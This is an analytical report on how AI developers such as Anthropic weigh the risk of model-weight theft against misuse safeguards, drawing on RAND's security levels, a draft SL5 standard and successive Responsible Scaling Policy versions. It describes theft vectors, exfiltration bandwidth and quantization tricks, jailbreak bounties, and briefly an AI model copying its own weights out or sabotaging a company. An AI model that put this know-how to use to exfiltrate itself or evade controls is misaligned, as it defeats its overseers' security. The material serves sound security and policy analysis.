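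The best case for a gate starts from the difficulty of measuring q. A company that wants to release a model can choose a low estimate, and an outsider would struggle to refute it. An auditor can more easily check a specific control, such as whether a second employee has to approve access to the weights. A gate also prevents a company from using better classifiers to make up for weak security. Under a discount, safeguards that stop 99% of the harm, combined with a 10% chance of theft, earn about 89% credit, the same as safeguards that stop 93% with a 4% chance of theft. But the first company is more likely to suffer a theft, which it could not undo and which would make its classifiers, monitoring and bans all fail together.

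The best case for a discount is that partial security has partial value. A company that just misses a gate gets no credit for classifiers that still stop most novices, while a company that just passes can leave theft out of its estimate. A discount keeps theft in the estimate at every level of security. It also helps a company decide what to improve. With s at 95% and q at 4%, halving the chance of theft cuts the remaining harm by 1.9 percentage points, and halving the safeguards' failures cuts it by 2.4. With s at 99%, halving the chance of theft cuts harm about four times as much as halving the failures.

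Some protections can receive full credit even while theft remains possible, because they work whether an attacker uses the product or a stolen copy of the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers can also reduce risk by making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, or less damaging if they do.

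A discount also creates a gate once a developer sets a limit on acceptable risk. Since s, the share of harm the safeguards stop, can't exceed 1, the credit can't exceed 1 − q, where q is the chance of theft. A developer that will accept 5% of the open-access harm has to keep q at or below 5%, however good its classifiers are. If they stop only 95% of the harm, q has to be zero. The discount therefore describes the effect of theft on risk more accurately than a gate does, but a gate is a reasonable way to enforce it when nobody can estimate q well. How strict the gate is should then depend on the adversary and the acceptable risk, and a developer that passes it should still count the remaining theft risk.

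### Theft in published safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some published safety cases and guidance for misuse safeguards assume that the weights will not be stolen. Others leave theft to a separate assessment or describe its likelihood in words. None of the examples here gives a numerical value for q.

Clymer and colleagues judge that no outsider seems likely to remove the safeguards, which amounts to assuming that q is zero. Yet their method could include theft with little change. When they simulate a sudden universal jailbreak, they assume that a model whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had any, which also fairly describes a stolen copy. The simulated risk climbs and then levels off at a higher rate, unless the developer steps in. To simulate theft instead, a developer would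 choose a random date for it, decide which attackers receive a copy, and assume that the developer could not step in.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases a "control safety case" on mitigations against misuse and covers the protection of weights in a separate section. As with the UK AI Security Institute's guidance, a safeguard assessment read on its own will therefore give s, when the reader needs s(1 − q).

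Anthropic comes closest to an estimate. It put a figure on the availability of public jailbreaks, but it has described the difficulty of theft only in words. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said the "vast majority of attackers" would find theft very challenging. In its February 2026 risk report, it changed this to "the majority of attackers". Readers can infer little about q from either phrase, because only one attacker needs to succeed. If a hundred groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10%.

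Anthropic avoided numbers, writing in 2025 that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm by this route. But a developer that can't estimate q could still work out how high q would have to be to change the decision to release. Reviewers could then ask whether the security in place makes a value that high implausible, which is easier than estimating q exactly.

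### Theft before release

If a developer doubts its safeguards, it can withhold the model. This closes the product route, but somebody can still steal the weights once training has produced them. In the two-route model, withholding therefore has the same effect as perfect safeguards, reducing the remaining harm to q but no lower.

Anthropic has at least one model that it keeps internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release Model 2 externally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and adds that it is for internal use only. The public can't jailbreak Model 2 without access to it, but anyone who stole its weights would have a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

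Withholding a model prevents (1 − q)(1 − s) of the open-access harm, the part that would have come through the product. With s at 95% and q at 4%, withholding removes 4.8 of the 8.8 percentage points of harm that releasing the model would leave. If security is so bad that q is 50%, releasing the model leaves 52.5% of the harm and withholding it leaves 50%. The worse the security is, the smaller the share of the remaining harm that a developer removes by withholding the product.

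A gate that applies only at release has a serious problem. If the weights are easy to steal, it would keep the product from customers without making the weights any harder to steal. A gate would do more to prevent theft if it applied before training, or before the developer copied the weights to more servers. OpenAI's policy partly does this by requiring safeguards during development for models at its Critical level.

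Withholding a model may still help more than the formula implies, because release can raise q. A popular product must run on many machines, often in several companies' data centres. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Release also shows potential thieves what the model can do. A developer can keep an internal model in fewer places, though the staff and systems that use it still need access.

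### The incentive to steal

So far the model has treated s and q as independent, but stronger safeguards may make theft more attractive. Anthropic makes this argument in an appendix to its August 2026 risk report, as summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company is closing other ways to get unrestricted use of its models or copy their abilities by checking customers more strictly, limiting arrangements under which it keeps no record of their traffic, and making its models' outputs less useful for distillation. As these alternatives become harder, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more worthwhile.

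The argument is plausible, but the commentary gives no figure for the effect. The two-route model shows how large the effect would have to be to matter. With s at 95% and q at 4%, the credit is 91.2%. Raising s to 99% lifts the credit to 95% if q stays the same. If the stricter safeguards also pushed q up to 5%, the credit would be 94%. q would have to almost double, to 7.9%, to cancel the whole improvement.

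Stricter safeguards could reduce the harm from novices while encouraging theft by the groups most capable of it. A novice whom the classifiers block cannot steal the model's weights instead, but a rival developer that had been distilling the model might be able to, and so might a state-backed team that had been using it through false accounts. Stricter safeguards could also create demand for stolen copies, because people whom the product refuses may pay for access to a copy that does not refuse them.

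None of this justifies weaker safeguards, since q would have to rise a lot to outweigh the benefit of stricter ones. But a developer that makes its safeguards stricter can't assume that its old estimate of q still applies, and may need better security to keep q from rising.

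## How is weight security measured, and what does each level require?

A developer can't observe how likely its weights are to be stolen, but it can compare its defences with what experts think would stop a given kind of attacker. The best-known guide is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. It used the interviews and published sources to identify 38 ways to steal weights and to define five classes of attacker, each with a matching security level.

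### How a thief could get in

RAND identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors, and sorts them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over staff accounts, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a spare copy of the weights on a less secure server. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software or distilling the model. The other four cover wiretaps and similar ways of reaching data on closed networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

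Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. A company has to defend against all of them, because strength in one category, such as software security, does not make up for weakness in another, such as protection against bribed engineers.

Recruiting that engineer may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that spies can hide who they work for and invent a cause that appeals to the target. For instance, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

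### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. An amateur operation is one person with limited skills, several days and up to $1,000. A professional opportunist has several weeks and up to $10,000. A crime syndicate is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. Company insiders have less money and skill than a syndicate but already have access. RAND puts the two in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

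The top two classes of attack are state operations. A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency is comparable to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. A top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

RAND then estimated how likely each class would be to succeed with each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

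| Attack | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Syndicates and insiders | States, standard operation | States, top priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
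| Reading signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are expert judgement. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them draft scores to correct, and held workshops where they could argue. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The published scores are rough averages, and RAND discarded claims that contradicted known cases. The experts agreed much more about attacks by amateurs and criminals than about attacks by states.

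A score is the chance that one operation completes one useful step, usually against an average technology company with only SL1 security. It shouldn't be used as q, the chance that an adversary obtains the weights, because a theft may take several steps. If it takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the theft succeeds about a third of the time. On the other hand, the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so they can try again or try another way in. The scores are more useful for deciding which defences a company needs against which adversaries.

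### The five levels

RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers had a score above 1 for the attack that the defence prevents. Each level also includes every control from the levels below.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some characteristic controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of who has accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; physical security keys for staff; security tests by an outside firm |
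| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; two people to approve sensitive code; background checks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Weights on physically separate machines; hardware limits on outbound data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; strict limits on suppliers |

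RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level, than about the others. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

SL2 mostly consists of applying good standard practice everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 a company needs a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of its staff if that is more, and at SL4 it needs about 100. It also needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail, because a state may know of several software flaws that nobody else has found.

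### What the main controls are for

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each extra copy is another one a company must guard. At SL2, researchers can make copies, even untracked ones, as long as every copy meets the same security requirements. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places and no more than 20 people can copy them. The experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

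Two-person approval stops one bribed employee, or a hacker using one employee's account, from acting alone. It covers changes to the code around the weights as well as the weights, since anyone who could quietly rewrite that code could copy the weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, because otherwise an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

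Any program that can read the weights can also leak them, so the higher levels restrict software too. At SL3, most staff use the model through narrow interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns only text. These interfaces need careful design, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

Isolating a network from the internet forces an attacker to get into the building, recruit someone inside or smuggle in malicious software. This is a serious obstacle for criminals, but RAND estimates that a top-priority state operation still has a 60% to 80% chance of reaching an isolated network.

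Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer does. The weights are readable only inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next important step, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), discussed below, still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers' commercial security plans don't cover physical attacks.

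### Limits on outbound data

Limits on outbound data work because models are very large. A thief who has beaten every other defence still has to move the file out, and the time this takes is the file's size divided by the connection speed. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so an intruder could take it over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 116 days. If the hardware enforces the limit, it slows the theft even before anyone notices, which gives the company more time to detect it.

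However, the thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with 4 bits per weight can still perform decently, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the 116 days to 29. For some designs, part of the model might be enough for dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

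This calls for a much lower limit. RAND's example limit for SL4 is that the total data leaving a protected site in a year, across all its connections, should be no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that averages about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

But answers to customers have to leave through the same connections. The table shows the trade-off for one site, assuming that each token takes four bytes and each customer receives 50 tokens a second.

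| Outbound limit | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes | Customers served at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 50,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 12 days | 500 |
| 1.6 kilobytes a second | 20 years | 2 years | 8 |

RAND reports a "heated debate" about these limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the figures, both groups could be right about different uses. A strict limit would barely affect a research team that needs only summary results, but a company could not run a popular chatbot from one site under the same limit. The company could add more sites, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into ten of them could take a tenth of the 100-gigabyte file from each and finish in about ten weeks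 instead of two years.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use less of the allowance. A company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them, or let the protected model plan experiments that weaker models outside would carry out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, so it would do little for a small model with dangerous abilities.

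### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

A company at SL4 would have to change much of how it works. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements, although a specially arranged service might. Popular machine-learning software relies on so many outside components that it would probably fail the security review, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. The security team could also veto product decisions that might weaken protection, even commercially important ones.

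In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. The experts were deeply divided about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against the most capable states. Nevo says that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them from those states. Building full-scale facilities that do both would cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies are unlikely to spend that much on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors who spent less.

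The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public description of what SL5 might involve. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

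Under the draft, the whole network for developing and running the model has no connection to the outside world. It sits in rooms built to the standards of US intelligence agencies, shielded so that radio signals can't escape. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. The weights stay in more restricted areas called weight enclaves, which run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and anything too large for its outbound limit leaves on encrypted physical media. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because those sites normally exchange huge amounts of data.

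Research would also slow down in more ordinary ways. A scientist studying a model's inner workings usually writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries something else. The draft bans such interactive work inside the enclaves, though it allows quicker experiments elsewhere on the network if they don't need the weights. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret US programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart said that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

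The effect on products could be even greater. In the talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft network has no publicly accessible parts and is designed mainly for a company whose model is most valuable for internal AI research. A model kept on that network would have no outside customers, so its developer would have no public product whose safeguards needed credit.

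RAND suggests a way that a developer might meet SL5 and still offer its model as a product. Companies already keep their most sensitive encryption keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND proposes a version for AI that would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no way to output the weights. Until someone develops these devices, a developer that sells access to its best model over the internet will probably have to accept less than SL5.

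### Anthropic's experiment with isolation

Anthropic has tried to find out how much of this security a working AI company could tolerate. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, included building a mock research environment under extreme security. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that the people involved could work on more general security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

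Anthropic reported the results on October 19. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices, and had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to an isolated network. It ran real kinds of work in the prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but did not say in the update how much was lost. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, and had started adding controls from the project to its real systems.

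These results are more encouraging than the company's view in May, but they fall well short of showing that SL5 is practical. Running a finished model in isolation is easier than training and studying one that way. Anthropic also said it had not focused on matching physical security, which the draft SL5 standard treats as the foundation for everything else.

A second project produced a prototype that checks whether the text leaving Anthropic's servers came from a particular set of weights. This could make outbound limits more effective, because an intruder might otherwise disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers, which would be hard to spot among millions of real ones. While building the prototype, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all its internal traffic of this kind, and these have so far revealed one harmless fault.

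Most of the company's effort is going into less dramatic work on a long list of security improvements, which since October has included the physical security of its data centres. It aims to complete a strong majority of the list by July 2027. RAND similarly recommends that companies get the controls at one level working well before they invest in the next. But it says companies that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest.

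### What the scale leaves out

RAND did not design the levels as a certification. It says that its lists of controls "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and advises security teams to adapt them. Whether a company has reached SL3 is therefore a judgement on which two assessors could reasonably disagree. In separate work, RAND outlined several possible enforcement systems, including one in which an industry consortium would certify companies.

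The levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A company could meet them and still lose the research methods behind its models, which might help a rival build something similar. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate five-level scale for these methods, with 44 attack vectors. Limits on outbound data do little to protect the methods because a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main defence is to limit how many people know the whole idea.

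Sabotage is outside the scale as well, although the draft SL5 standard covers it. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model that develops harmful aims might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this, but many of its defences against states would help.

The scale is also dated because AI has changed what attackers can do. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs no more than a 20% chance of finding and using an unknown software flaw. By May 2025, as Thiergart noted, someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the core of the Linux operating system. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money, and AI increases what attackers can do with each. In 2026, Anthropic compared an automated system with the people it pays to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched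 or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. That was a test of jailbreaking, but a similar gain in hacking would let a few people do what RAND expected of a crime syndicate.

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic built its system to test its own safeguards. By January 2027, it also wants AI to search detailed records of its internal work for signs of spies or intruders. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate before deploying it.

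As attackers improve, a company needs stronger controls to stay at the same level. RAND defines SL3 as security that can probably stop a crime syndicate, and its list of controls is a 2024 estimate of what that takes. A company could have every control on the list and still not be secure against a syndicate that uses current AI.

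## How has Anthropic tied its safeguards to weight security?

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. For more than two years, the policy made weight security a condition for training and releasing models with dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, but turned the stronger security it had expected to need later into a recommendation for the whole industry.

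### Paired standards

In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the commitments took an if-then form. For example, if a model could help make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as a stricter set for more dangerous models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it was hard to specify protections for models several generations away.

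In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed lists of ASL-3 measures with broader standards for deployment and security, and specified which standards each capability threshold required. Version 2.1, from March 2025, had four thresholds.

| What the model can do | Deployment standard | Security standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, against thieves other than states |
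| Substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| Fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | None | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | None | At least ASL-4, against states |

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It needed red-team results showing that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously useful help, and it had to be able to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that a model with published weights might be unable to pass these tests, because further training would probably remove its safeguards easily. The standard therefore assumed that Anthropic would keep control of the weights.

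The ASL-3 Security Standard required strong protection against most attackers, including activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this list covers any corporate espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its staff in security work and had to plan audits and tests by outside experts.

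The standard covered neither state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic nor about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That is plausible if a state uses the model itself, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps novices. But the state could also leak the model or have it stolen, and novices could then use it.

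### Deadlines and consequences

Anthropic ran full tests when a model was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of smaller improvements had built up. It aimed to reach a decision within about a month. Testers had to assume somebody might steal the weights, so they used versions without refusal training. If they could not show that a model was well below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

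Such a model had to meet the required standards before release. If Anthropic could not meet one immediately, it had to act promptly and use stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance. For a deployment problem, it might block some answers or switch to a weaker model, and it would withdraw the model from use if no stopgap was good enough. For a security problem, it might move the weights to an isolated network, and it would delete them if no stopgap was good enough.

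Anthropic would also pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard, but it would not have to meet the deployment standard to resume. This makes sense because a thief can steal a model's weights before its release.

These rules were strict as written, but Anthropic enforced them itself. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had met a standard and informed the board before going ahead. Anthropic also said it might lower its standards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk for the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

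### The change of May 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to guard against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert working secretly for an intelligence agency. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.2 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuous access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, an employee who can't hack could count as sophisticated. The standard now covered only employees without such access, who were the least able to steal the weights.

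On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need. It warned that theft of the weights could give a weapon-maker "persistent and unfettered access". Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls and had 5.2% of its staff working on security, just above the minimum it had expected to need.

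The next day, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in his *Quick takes* (2025), welcomed the protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. The policy does not specify how many employees the exclusion covers or exactly which systems count as processing the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger from weapons at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and the company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause such widespread use. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so these employees did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate junior research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

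This argument is good for employees who might build a weapon themselves, because very few would, but much weaker for employees who might leak the model, because one leak could give large numbers of people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. As an invented example, if 50 employees had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 5%. If safeguards stopped 95% of the harm from the product, the expected harm from leaked copies would roughly equal the harm the safeguards failed to stop.

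Anthropic did have a control aimed at the people it had excluded. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. But after the change, Anthropic no longer had to show, before releasing a model, that such controls could stop these employees. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the older wording.

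There was a second dispute about the release of Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released the model without meeting a 2023 promise about ASL-4. In version 2.1, the company had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds did not fall naturally into levels.

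### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security recommended for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
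| Significantly help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4, depending on the adversaries |
| Sabotage an AI company or government that relies on it | Report on its abilities, monitoring and risk | None specified |
| Fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Research into much stronger security, closer monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, and better tests | Roughly SL4 |

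For every threshold except sabotage, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument covering harm through both the product and stolen weights. For known weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For AI that greatly speeds up research, it has to extend to teams backed by the most powerful states, and a separate argument has to cover employees, including the chief executive. This recommendation is much broader than the insider rule of May 2025, but Anthropic has not committed to following it unilaterally.

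RAND did not design SL4 to stop the top-priority operations of the most powerful states, so it looks low for a test that includes teams backed by those states. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members would not need to guard against theft by one another.

The change matters most for future models. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which meant protection against states. Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans to research stronger security but does not promise to reach a particular level by the time it has such a model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had presented some of the new recommendations as unilateral commitments in the old policy.

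Anthropic has also dropped the rules about withdrawing a model, deleting its weights or pausing training. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss how its protections compare with its recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

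### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the split is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

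In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also blamed unclear test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that were very hard for one company to meet. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible as an example of the last problem. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

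The argument has some force for theft. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and each faces a 10% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%. If one developer reduces its own chance to 1%, the combined chance falls only to about 20%, because a thief can still steal from the other two.

But the argument is much weaker if one developer is ahead, because stealing from a rival would not give the thief an equally capable model. A company can also improve its security without stopping work altogether, although the strictest measures would slow it down. Version 3.0 partly allows for this. Anthropic promises that if it clearly has the lead with a model that can greatly accelerate research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises that if all competitors with such models have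 strong protections, it will delay if necessary to match those protections.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker protections. He also objects that nothing in the policy blocks a release, that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and that it has dropped the preparations that would make a pause possible. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself to do so.

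Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic gave up a formal gate, though the old gate was weaker than it looked. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 security in detail, and it had changed the ASL-3 standard eight days before first relying on it. But it had to make that change in a public document, where the old and new versions could be compared, and a critic noticed within days. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could weaken its security by gradually changing what it counts as a strong argument, which would be harder to spot.

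Later versions have not restored the gate. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says version 3.1, from April, clarified the threshold for accelerating research and stated more plainly that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's summaries of these three versions mention no change to weight security. Anthropic introduced version 3.4 on 8 July and kept the same division into industry recommendations, a roadmap, Risk Reports and commitments about competitors.

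### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy shows how the company combines classifiers and weight security. For known chemical and biological weapons, the report starts with what the models could do for someone with full access. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on a plan to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was just below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors.

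Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It gave ASL-3 protections to every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, and concluded that these models might have crossed the threshold for known weapons.

The report then considers eight ways a weapon-maker might get sustained help from a protected model, one of which Anthropic redacted. Three involve jailbreaks that are public, privately discovered or bought. The weapon-maker might also misuse a trusted customer's access, or ask questions that seem harmless. The other two disclosed ways are stealing the weights and using a copy that someone else has stolen and made widely available.

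Anthropic offers much more evidence about jailbreaks than about theft. It paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month had been trying to find one since May 2025. Anthropic says that hackers and outside testers found some jailbreaks, and that it had repaired all but the most recent. For theft, an appendix lists ten security controls, including limits on outbound data, a second person's approval for access, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. These measures are sensible, but the appendix gives no results from simulated thefts, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the weights are hard to steal.

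Anthropic judged the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It also concluded that its arguments about both the product and theft of the model weights were strong enough to meet its own recommendation for the industry.

### Would the conclusion stand without weight security?

Anthropic argues that its weaker models with only ASL-2 protections, such as Claude Sonnet 4, add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to dangerous people. Stealing one would not give a weapon-maker enough help to matter, so this conclusion does not depend on weight security.

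The case for the stronger models does depend on the claim that theft is difficult. Anthropic cannot rule out that these models would significantly help a novice, and its classifiers do not work on a stolen copy. Without that claim, Anthropic would lack a strong argument about theft and could not say that it met its own recommendation. The overall risk might still be low, since even people with full access to Opus 4 made critical errors in the trial, but Anthropic does not argue that these errors would be enough to keep it low.

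Anthropic's estimate for public jailbreaks, at most one day in five to ten, gives a rough idea of how difficult theft would have to be, because the company treated the risk as low at that level. A stolen copy that spreads to the public is available every day from then on. If the chance of this happening is p each year, the expected share of days on which a public copy exists over T years is

1 + [1 − (1 − p)^T] / [T ln(1 − p)]

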